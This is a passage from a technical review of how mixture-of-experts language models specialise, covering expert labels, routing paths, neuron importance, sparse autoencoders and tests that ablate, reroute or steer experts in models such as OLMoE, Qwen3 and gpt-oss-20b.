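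*RouterInterp* tried the same labelling method on a harder test, with a stricter scorer and 15 passages in which the expert ran and 85 in which it didn't. The mean F1 score was 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 for OLMoE. Accepting every passage would have scored 0.26. The labels were therefore nearly useless for predicting when an OLMoE expert would run, and about 19 percent of them were so narrow that they scored zero. These results aren't directly comparable with the Hamburg researchers' scores, and the retest measured how well the labels predicted when the router selects an expert, while the Hamburg researchers had set out to describe the expert's strongest effects.

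### Four kinds of expert

The Hamburg researchers sort the labels into four kinds. They number layers and experts from 0.

| Kind | Example | Where its effect is large | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical suffixes, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Word fragments that continue rare terms |
| Syntactic | ERNIE 4.5, layer 15, expert 0 | Coordinating words, such as "and" in "boots and the like" | "like", "alike" |
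| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Patents and other legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Closing braces |

Some experts are narrower still. One in layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to mentions of the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. One in layer 14 of OLMoE helps predict the vocabulary of role-playing games. It activates mostly on words like "and", "of" and "into", and when the passage is about a game, it makes words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon" more likely to come next.

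Some of the labels they give experts don't fit their conclusion that experts are neither domain specialists nor token processors, and instead perform fine-grained tasks. The patent expert is a domain specialist in the ordinary sense. In OLMoE's last two layers, several experts have labels that refer only to an opening letter or two, such as "b", "f" or "fl", which makes them token processors. Many of the labels in layer 1 are also nearly interchangeable. One of them, "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers", could describe a dozen other experts in that layer.

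Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found specialties narrower than code or mathematics. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature's activation. They labelled each expert by the features it mainly supplied. For one expert in layer 30, 86.7 percent of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 percent for the other experts. Other experts mainly supplied features about front-end web code or geometry, and one covered both algorithms and physical fitness.

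Java and geometry, though, are small subjects rather than operations like closing a bracket. When Zhuo and colleagues had a language model group all 128 labels in the layer, 36 experts fell into groups that weren't about a subject, such as punctuation and document structure. A single layer seems to contain both experts that specialize in a subject and experts that specialize in the form of the text.

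### The trigger-and-target test

A label can describe the passages on which an expert is most active without showing whether the expert influences the model's answer. To test for that influence, the Hamburg researchers picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, they had Gemini write 20 test cases from the label alone, each with a trigger word on which the expert should run and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They checked the cases by hand and measured how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target word's score.

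When a prompt was written for a particular expert, that expert was usually the largest contributor or among the top eight. In 80 percent of cases where the prompt was written for a different expert, the router did not select it at all.

Both figures need to be compared with a baseline. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so a selected expert will be among the top eight contributors unless it pushes the target word down. If the router used all experts equally, it would leave any given expert out 87.5 percent of the time, so 80 percent on the control prompts doesn't show unusual selectivity. But the router selected these experts consistently on prompts written from their labels and about a fifth of the time on other prompts, and this difference is good evidence that the labels capture something real.

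Attribution is weaker evidence that the experts matter to the answer, because it estimates only what an expert adds directly to the target word's score. It leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, and it can't show whether the rest of the model would compensate if the expert were removed. Masking the expert tests both. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) studied OLMoE and two other models and found that neither an expert's average output size nor how often the router selected it reliably predicted how much removing it would hurt the prediction at a given token. An average is cruder than the token-by-token measure behind the labels, but the finding does show that experts with large outputs can be dispensable.

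Masking can also overturn an apparent specialty. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) masked six sets of experts in Cohere's Command A+ that routing counts had linked to particular languages or skills. Only the Arabic set reliably caused selective damage when masked.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports a masking test of expert labels in a small model whose experts have one neuron each. Blocking an expert labelled for time words cut the probability of such words by 34 percent, and blocking one labelled for place names cut theirs by 23 percent. Blocking the experts for number words and for connectives such as "Moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. The Hamburg researchers recommend this kind of check and call their own labels "tentative summaries".

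### Measuring narrowness without labels

A label also depends on the language model that writes it, so the Hamburg researchers added a measure that uses no labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, first into 10 clusters and then into finer sets of up to 5,000. At 1,000 clusters, there is one for economic terms. At 5,000, there is one for bees. For each expert they worked out the share $P(c)$ of its promoted tokens that fall in each cluster $c$, and compared it with the layer's average share $Q(c)$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

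$$S = \tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. An expert that processed few tokens could score above 0 by chance, so the paper subtracts the score that the same number of random draws would give.

The number of clusters matters, for example, when a vocabulary has four fine clusters that merge into two broad ones and a layer promotes all four equally.

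| Expert | Closing brackets | Other punctuation | Animals | Plants | Score, 2 broad clusters | Score, 4 fine clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Broad | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The narrow expert favours brackets over other punctuation. Merging brackets and other punctuation into a single cluster for symbols hides that preference, because the expert promotes symbols overall exactly as often as its layer does. The broad expert favours living things in general, so finer clusters reveal nothing more. A much higher score with fine clusters than with broad ones therefore suggests a narrow specialty.

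OLMoE's late layers show this pattern. The researchers also calculated the score for the tokens each expert receives, which makes it possible to compare an expert's input with its output:

| OLMoE expert | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX braces (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
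| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The brace expert receives a nearly average mix of tokens but promotes a very unusual mix. In contrast, the router sends the name expert distinctive fragments of names, and that expert promotes a wide variety of other fragments.

Some increase in divergence is expected for any expert, because splitting a cluster in two can raise the divergence or leave it unchanged but can't lower it. Only the size of the increase is informative, and the brace expert's sevenfold increase is large. Zhuo and colleagues object that the researchers chose the numbers of clusters by hand, so the measure shows only which of the chosen levels fits an expert best.

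The measure is good evidence against broad subject specialists in the late layers. It is weaker evidence that experts perform operations, because the role-playing expert has much the same profile as the brace expert, even though role-playing games are a subject rather than an operation.

### Are experts' neurons easier to read?

The Hamburg researchers had reason to expect that one sentence could describe a whole expert. In a dense model, where each layer has one feed-forward block that runs for every token, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If the neurons inside an expert each respond to fewer unrelated things, the expert as a whole should be easier to describe.

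One study used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations of a few neurons. It probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones for 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts and import statements in code, using 1 to 64 neurons at a time. For each concept, it reported the result from the best layer in a dense model and the best expert in a mixture-of-experts model. One neuron was often enough in the mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually needed more. OLMoE even did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total number of parameters. The advantage was smallest in Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts for each token.

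The comparison favours mixture-of-experts models, because they offer many more chances to find a good neuron. For each concept and number of neurons, the researchers trained one probe per layer in a dense model and one per expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The dense Qwen3-4B therefore had 36 probes, while Qwen3-30B-A3B had 6,144. Each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If the router used the experts equally, each would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens per concept, with roughly 80 of those used for testing. With samples this small, the best of 6,144 scores will be partly due to luck.

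The router also partly sorts the text before it reaches an expert, so a neuron that responds to both Python loops and French verbs will look like a pure loop detector in an expert that receives no French. This makes the model easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the neuron would respond to only one thing if it received all the text.

Dense models may not be so hard to interpret either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons can give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

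### One expert in place of six

If one expert accounted for nearly all of the experts' effect on a token, it would be easier to think of that expert as being in charge. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, tested for this in DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and selects six for each token. They added only the highest-weighted expert's output to the hidden state and compared the result with that of adding all six outputs. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers. When the model used one routed expert per layer instead of six, perplexity rose by only about 5 percent.

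The similarity figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because both vectors include the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose that state is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1), and the six together add (0, −1). The contributions are opposites, yet the resulting vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

The perplexity result is stronger because it measures the whole model's predictions, but DeepSeekMoE's two shared experts per layer were still running. Even if one routed expert is enough, the top one may not be especially important. Engmann and colleagues removed OLMoE's selected experts one layer at a time, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight, which left only the lowest-weighted expert, raised the average loss by less than 0.083, or under 9 percent in perplexity. In the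 final layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, so the model depends much more on the removed experts there.

Zhuo and colleagues found that in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leading expert supplied 51 percent of a feature's activation on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23 percent. One expert often dominates a particular feature, but many features are active at each token and different experts can lead on different ones, so that expert doesn't necessarily dominate the processing of the whole token.

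### Roles and aims

A subagent should pursue its aim by different means in different contexts. For example, an expert that aimed to keep LaTeX formulas valid would make a closing brace more likely when one was missing and less likely when the formula already had one too many. An expert that simply promotes braces inside dense formulas would make one more likely in both cases. The Hamburg researchers' examples fit this simpler description, but the researchers did not test the expert on formulas with an extra closing brace.

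None of the labels describes an aim. A few contain words like "purpose" or "intent", but those words refer to grammar, such as the "to" in "she left early to catch the train". Another OLMoE expert's label is about morality, ethics and religion, which are topics, not aims.

The method would probably miss an expert's goal if it had one. An expert that aimed to prevent harm would promote opposite words for a poisoner and for someone treating a poisoning, and Gemini might well write a muddled label with a low score. Experts whose labels fail are therefore a better place to look for goals than those whose labels succeed. The five failures that the researchers examined had more ordinary causes, mainly labels that were too narrow or that described a coincidence instead of the pattern.

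Also, few of the snippets would show a model deciding whether to help someone, because they were 32 tokens long and came from a general collection of text.

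## Whether a single expert is the right unit

An expert's strongest effects can often be described in one sentence, but the router also selects it for many other tokens. If those tokens have little in common, a name like "the patent expert" describes only part of what the expert does. The unit that specializes might then be smaller than an expert, such as a neuron, or larger, such as a group of experts or a path through the layers.

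### Unrelated features in one expert

Ordinary text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. *RouterInterp* contrasts two ways they could be divided. Each expert could handle related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or it could handle an unrelated assortment, which the paper calls superposed specialization. The name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

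To compare the two, the researchers needed a list of the features in each hidden state, and they got it from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

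TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many entries each come to represent one recognisable property of the text. The OLMoE autoencoders have 32,768 features, with at most 32 active per token.

For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single coherent domain, all 20 features should land in one cluster. If its features were a random assortment, the expected number of clusters would be

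$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The experts were somewhat more coherent than chance, but closer to a random assortment than to a single domain. One expert responded to C++ preprocessor directives as well as to herbs and spices.

Requiring an expert's features to fall in a single cluster is a strict test, though. With 50 clusters for all kinds of text, an expert that specializes in medicine could easily have features in separate clusters for drugs, anatomy and hospitals. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so some experts' related features may have been assigned to others. Neither problem explains why one expert would handle both spices and C++.

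*RouterInterp* offers interference as an explanation. When two features share neurons, an expert can process either one cleanly on its own, but their effects mix if both are present in the same token. Features of a single subject often occur together, so they would often interfere if they shared an expert. A spice and a preprocessor directive almost never occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference. Load balancing within small batches may also contribute, because it spreads each subject's tokens over all the experts.

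The researchers tested the pattern that this argument predicts but did not test the interference itself. They also did not determine whether an expert's features need similar processing despite their different meanings. If the features do, the expert could still be performing one narrow operation that clustering by meaning would hide.

### Descriptions that list several uses

If each expert handles an assortment of inputs, a good description of an expert should read like a list. *RouterInterp* builds such descriptions from 45 features per expert. For each feature, a language model looks at passages in which the feature is active and compares those where the router selects the expert with those where it doesn't. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the router will select the expert in new passages.

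The mean F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, against 0.30 for a lookup of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert. For OLMoE it was 0.60 against 0.34. Some of the gain comes from using a language model at all, since descriptions it wrote from common pairs of neighbouring tokens scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

A score of 0.49 also leaves a lot unexplained. At the average precision and recall, a description would match about 10 of the 15 passages in which the expert ran and about 11 of the 85 in which it didn't.

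The Hamburg researchers tested their one-sentence labels on each expert's strongest uses, so the labels' higher scores don't contradict this result. The missing measurement is how much of an expert's total effect comes from its strongest uses. If patents accounted for most of an expert's effect, "the patent expert" would be a fair name even if only a small share of its tokens came from patents.

### Important neurons

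Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization in the neurons inside experts. They scored the importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ for a collection of text $D$ as

$$I_i^e(D) = \Big(\sum_{t\in D}\big[g_e(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert w_i\rVert$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $g_e(t)$ is the expert's router weight, which is zero when the expert doesn't run, and $w_i$ is the vector the neuron adds to the expert's output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 at one token, where its expert's weight is 0.5, and 4 at another, where the weight is 0.25. The product of activation and weight is 1 at both tokens, so the square root is 1.41. If $w_i$ has length 0.5, the score is 0.71.

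They measured this in six models on nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared as free text and as multiple-choice questions, but code appeared only as free text. In every layer, they took the top 6.25 percent of neurons for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Random sets would share about 6 percent.

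This is strong evidence that different text uses different neurons, but "domain" describes the difference imprecisely. Both samples in each group came from the same datasets, so they shared a style as well as a subject. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35 percent of their important neurons, averaged across several neuron-set sizes.

Zhou and colleagues report that token types found in every domain account for some of the overlap between domains, but that the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap largely persisted on these tokens.

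### Where those neurons are

Some experts have more than their share of a domain's important neurons. To find these experts, Zhou and colleagues considered only neurons that were important for exactly one of the nine groups. If code accounts for 10 percent of these neurons in a layer but 30 percent of those in one expert, that expert has three times its expected share. They counted an expert as enriched for a domain when the excess was statistically significant.

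| Model | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 16% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 18% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 23% | 66% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 17% | 72% |

In new text, the routers also sent these enriched experts a larger share of the tokens from their own domain than from other domains. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE.

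For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 percent is about 21 of the 128 experts in each layer for each domain. Nine groups of 21 would need 189 experts, so many experts must be enriched for more than one group. This overlap helps explain why some studies find domain specialists and others don't. The router sends each domain's tokens to some experts more often than others, but most experts contain neurons for several domains.

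Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the choice of expert fully explained why samples from the same domain share important neurons. They kept the number of important neurons in each expert the same but picked the neurons at random. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two samples from the same domain would then share about 38 percent of these neurons, but they actually share 66 percent. Much of the overlap therefore comes from which experts contain the neurons, and the rest depends on particular neurons inside those experts.

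Those neurons can change even when routing is stable, so an expert that receives the same tokens throughout training may process them quite differently by the end. In OLMoE's training, Zhou and colleagues found many pairs of successive checkpoints where at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts, yet the ranking of neurons by importance shifted noticeably. Between the first and last checkpoints of pre-training, the rank correlation of neuron importance was only 0.34.

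### The case for keeping experts as a unit

Zhou and colleagues' results are mixed on whether removing the least important neurons does less damage than removing whole experts, as it should if neurons are simply the better unit. The full GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 74.7 across 11 tasks. It averaged 71.9 after their better method removed a quarter of the neurons, and 69.0 after an existing method removed a quarter of the experts. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 78.5 in full, fell to 52.7 when their better method removed half the neurons and only to 60.8 when half the experts were removed. The methods used different texts to decide what to remove, so this isn't a clean comparison of units.

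Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, found that knowing which expert produced an output helps explain that output. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and gave each of the 128 experts its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selected an expert, the autoencoder could use only that expert's dictionary. This design explained 51.8 percent of the variation in the experts' outputs. An equally large autoencoder organised by router rank (the top-scoring expert, the second and so on) explained 48.1 percent. When they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert in the first design, it explained 38.7 percent.

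Part of this advantage is built into the architecture. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing which expert produced an output therefore narrows down where that output can lie. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the advantage this explains, or test whether people can interpret the features. Their result supports treating the expert as a unit of computation, but it does not show that an expert specializes in a subject.

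### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Whatever unit one prefers, the router's part in forming it is simple. Its scores are a linear function of the hidden state, so the difference between two tokens' scores is $Wh_i - Wh_j = W(h_i-h_j)$. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick turn this into a bound, their Proposition 1:

$$\lVert Wh_i - Wh_j\rVert \le \lVert W\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_i-h_j)\rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

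$\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The proof splits $h_i-h_j$ into the part along these directions and the remainder, then applies the triangle inequality. The factor $\lVert W\Pi\rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a difference along these directions. If nearly all the variation lies along these directions, the last term is small, and tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores.

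Hidden states can be far apart and still get the same router scores. For example, if a router has two experts with the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) both get the scores 2 and 1, because both rows give the third number zero weight. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in five trained models, pairs of tokens with close hidden states had close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states could have either close or distant scores. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these measurements support only the claim that they are sufficient.

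Small changes in the scores can still change which experts are selected when the scores on either side of the cut-off are close. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selection stays the same as long as every score changes by less than half the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out. If the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and the layer selects two experts, the gap is 0.9, so changes below 0.45 don't affect the selection. If the second and third scores were 1.00 and 0.99, changes of just over 0.005 could swap those two experts.

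Routing therefore depends on context to the extent that the hidden state does, as the earlier comparison of "apple" in two sentences showed. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same pattern when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one.

An expert's specialty is also only as easy to understand as the hidden states the router sends it, and these don't always group text as a person would. In the competition mathematics solutions discussed earlier, the most-used experts for different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by only about 60 percent, no more than those for one model's solutions to different problems. (Two sets of 20 experts that share 15 overlap by 15/25, or 60 percent.) The overlap was much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly, so the low figure reflects differences between the models and not just chance variation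 between attempts.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A description based on prompts can also fail once the model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an open model, pairs of related requests. One pair asked for different concepts explained in the same style, another for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third for competition problems solved in different languages. While processing the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both requests in each pair. During the answers, expert use stayed similar in some cases and diverged sharply in others, and it was not possible to predict which from the prompts.

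A study that looks only at prompts can miss experts that are important for writing answers. In a pruning experiment on gpt-oss-20b, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The prediction loss on prompts from four subjects rose by less than 10 percent, but it rose substantially when they included the answers.

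Most labels and feature lists for experts come from ordinary documents, which a model processes as it would a prompt. They could be accurate for those documents but miss what an expert contributes when the model writes its own replies.

### Groups and paths

The experts enriched for a domain form a loose group in each layer, and some experts belong to several groups. Others, such as those in the standing committee, rank highly across many subjects. A group can therefore cover a domain better than any single expert, but the groups overlap too much to resemble separate departments.

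In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue that the natural unit is a token's path through the layers. They recorded only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, marked a variable's type in Python or separated hours from minutes. They also tracked about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert in all nine. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat.

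Some of this coherence comes from how finely the paths divide the text. With 32 experts per layer, nine choices allow about 35 trillion combinations, so tokens that share a path would have a lot in common under almost any reasonable way of sorting them.

A comparison in the same paper supports this objection but also shows that the part of the hidden state that affects routing groups more varied words together than the rest does. Ye and colleagues split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't, like the third number in the example above. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using the first part, the second part or the whole hidden state, then grouped tokens with the same sequence of clusters. At least 95 percent of the groups were interpretable in all three cases. But when they used the part that affects routing, ten tokens from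 a group included 4.3 different vocabulary entries on average. The average was 1.1 with the other part and 1.4 with the whole state, so those groups were mostly one word repeated.

Paths seem to sort tokens by function more than by wording, at least in the middle layers, but this doesn't mean that each path has one meaning.

### Forcing a token onto another path

If a path has a meaning, forcing tokens onto it should predictably change what the model writes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found the top expert in each layer for tokens of a certain kind, then added a fixed amount to those experts' scores as the model wrote.

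Moving a colon in Python code onto the path for clock times made the model write strings of digits instead of variable types. Digits rose from 9 to 79 percent of the output, compared with 2 percent on a random path. Steering only the first token raised the share to 21 percent, and steering the first four raised it to 60 percent. Once the model has written a few digits, they become part of the text and make more digits likely.

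Paths for subjects had much weaker effects. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words from 0.12% to 0.83%. This is clear evidence of a link across languages, but the text hardly changed. Of nine subjects, only religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one. Steering towards nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each path has one meaning.

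The method also exaggerates normal routing by raising the top expert's weight from about 0.42, which is usual in this model, to about 0.96. At a weight close to normal, the religion experts still made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as without steering. The effect disappeared at 0.125, the weight each expert would have if eight shared it equally. Random experts didn't make religious words more likely at any weight, so the effect depends on which experts are steered as well as on their weight.

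The effect also came from many layers together. Steering only the few experts shared by the Chinese and English words for a concept had a much weaker effect than steering the whole middle band of layers. Athmaram and colleagues also found some effect for religion in Qwen1.5-MoE, but none in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### How routing carries over between layers

A path would be a poor unit if it were a string of unrelated choices. Even counting only one expert per layer, gpt-oss-20b has $32^{24}$ possible paths, or about $10^{36}$, far more than the tokens in any training set. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that a model can't learn meaningful structure over so many paths. They trained models in which consecutive layers share router parameters, which improved predictions and benchmark results at 0.9 billion and 16 billion parameters.

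Layers share some routing structure even when each has its own router. Labzin and colleagues looked for this structure in four models, including OLMoE. They first reduced each hidden state to the coordinates that can change the experts' relative scores. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer but only 63 such coordinates, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the relative scores unchanged.

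Each layer has its own coordinate system, so they next rotated the coordinates to bring each token's positions in different layers as close together as possible. Finally, they fitted a single rule to predict a token's position $z$ in one layer from its position in the layer before:

$$z_{\ell+1} \approx A\,z_\ell + b$$

The same $A$ and $b$ apply at every layer. In OLMoE, this shared rule predicted 49 percent of the variation, compared with 55 percent when each pair of layers had its own rule. Across the four models, the shared rule kept 79 to 90 percent of the separate rules' predictive power. Without the rotation, a shared rule predicted only 5 percent of the variation in OLMoE. Ye and colleagues had found that the part of the hidden state that drives routing changes greatly from one layer to the next. These results suggest that much of that change is a change of coordinates.

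The shared structure has limits, and about half of the variation in OLMoE remains unpredicted. Averaging or sharing the weights of the trained routers badly damaged the models because the experts in different layers are not interchangeable. Labzin and colleagues replaced the routing coordinates with predicted ones, which raised the loss by only 0.03 when done in two OLMoE layers but by 0.30 when done in ten layers of a small Phi model.

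A token's routing choices in successive layers are related, but this doesn't make its path through the experts an agent. Hidden states change gradually as layers add to them, and that alone would produce some regularity in routing.

### How much the router decides

The layers below a router largely determine which expert it picks, so the router does less choosing than its name suggests. In gpt-oss-20b, a router's scores depend on at most 32 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions. Across six models, Ye and colleagues could predict the top expert 38 to 78 percent of the time from just the 2 percent of entries in the hidden state with the largest values, compared with 1 to 4 percent of the time from a random 2 percent.

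Replacing a trained router with the K-means router raises the loss only slightly, which supports the same conclusion. Ahrac and colleagues found that the loss rose by 0.044 for tokens near the boundary between experts and by 0.016 for the clearest cases, so trained routers do something useful for tokens near the boundary that matching by resemblance does not.

Router scores also reflect how familiar the text is. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the words of ordinary passages, the highest probability the router assigned to any expert fell. This fits the idea that a router's weights record the kinds of tokens its experts received in training.

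The choice of expert still matters, as the steering experiments show. But any purpose served by the router's choice must already be present in the hidden state or have been built into the router's fixed weights by training.

The experts, however, receive the whole hidden state, including the part that doesn't affect routing. Suppose earlier layers use that part to mark a request as dangerous. The router would select the same experts as for a harmless request, but those experts could still respond differently to the two. Neither the routing counts for that layer nor the path up to that point would show a difference.

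## Testing how much the choice of expert matters

If experts were distinct agents, swapping one for another should change the model's behavior in a characteristic way, as replacing a cautious committee member with a reckless one changes how the committee votes. In tests of increasing strength, researchers have removed one expert at one token, sent a token to a different set of experts, replaced a trained router with a random one, and trained models that never had a learned router. Nearly all of these tests measure how well the model predicts text or answers questions, so they are better evidence about skills than about aims.

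### Removing an expert

Engmann and colleagues set one expert's output to zero at a single token and left the other selected experts and their weights unchanged. At each of 200 positions per layer, they ranked the selected experts by a statistic such as how often each one runs. They removed the top-ranked expert, restored it, and then removed the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic tracked importance, removing the top-ranked expert would do more harm. They ran 60 such comparisons, covering four statistics and five layers in each of three models, and found no reliable difference in any of them.

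In 14 of the 15 layers tested, even the router's own weight for the token did not predict which expert's removal would hurt more. The exception was the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations) and removing one expert shifts the hidden state about 41 times as far as in the first layer.

Removing a single expert can still have a specific effect. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the model with one-neuron experts in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* gave "brain" a probability of 15.6 percent. Removing the top expert in one layer cut this to 3.9 percent, the largest single-expert effect the paper reports. A role in medical vocabulary would be enough to explain the drop, so we don't need to assume that the expert has an aim.

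In an earlier test at DeepSeek, Dai and colleagues blocked some of the highest-scoring experts for every token and let the router choose from the rest. They compared a 2-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, with 63 small routed experts per layer, to an older type of model with 16 large experts and the same prediction loss. As they blocked more experts, the loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE, so its experts were harder to replace.

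Dai and colleagues also disabled DeepSeekMoE's shared expert and ran one extra routed expert in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83 percent increase in perplexity. They conclude that the shared expert holds basic knowledge that the routed experts lack. That may be right, but later layers had received the shared expert's output for every token in training, so removing it could do great damage whatever it contained.

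### Sending a token to other experts

Yoon and colleagues kept the amount of computation the same and changed only which experts ran. They had four models solve hard mathematics problems and kept solutions that reached the correct answer. At each token of a solution, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in one layer and drew 32 alternative sets from them:

$$S^{(g)} = \text{TopK}_i\left(s_i + \epsilon_i^{(g)}\right)$$

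Here $s_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$, and $\epsilon_i^{(g)}$ is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, with a new draw for each set. This is equivalent to picking experts one after another according to their softmax probabilities, so high-scoring experts still appear most often. Every set had the model's usual number of experts. The layer recalculated the weights for each set, the rest of the model ran as usual, and the researchers recorded the probability $p(S)$ the model gave the next token of the correct solution.

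They then sorted the tokens by the average over the 32 alternatives:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{g=1}^{32} p\left(S^{(g)}\right)$$

A token is "confident" if $\bar p$ is above 0.9 and "fragile" if it is 0.5 or less. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 79 percent of tokens were confident. For these tokens, the best route beat the standard one by only 0.2 percentage points. The route mattered much more for fragile tokens. If the best route were random, the standard route would be the best of the 33 for 3.0 percent of fragile tokens.

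| Layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fragile share of tokens | Standard route was best | Probability of correct token, standard route | Same, best route | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 4.1% | 36.9% | 48.3% | 11.4 |
| 24 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 12.8 |
| 47 (last) | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |

In the last layers of the other models, the gap was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OLMoE's router did somewhat better than the others, choosing the best route for 6.4 percent of fragile tokens.

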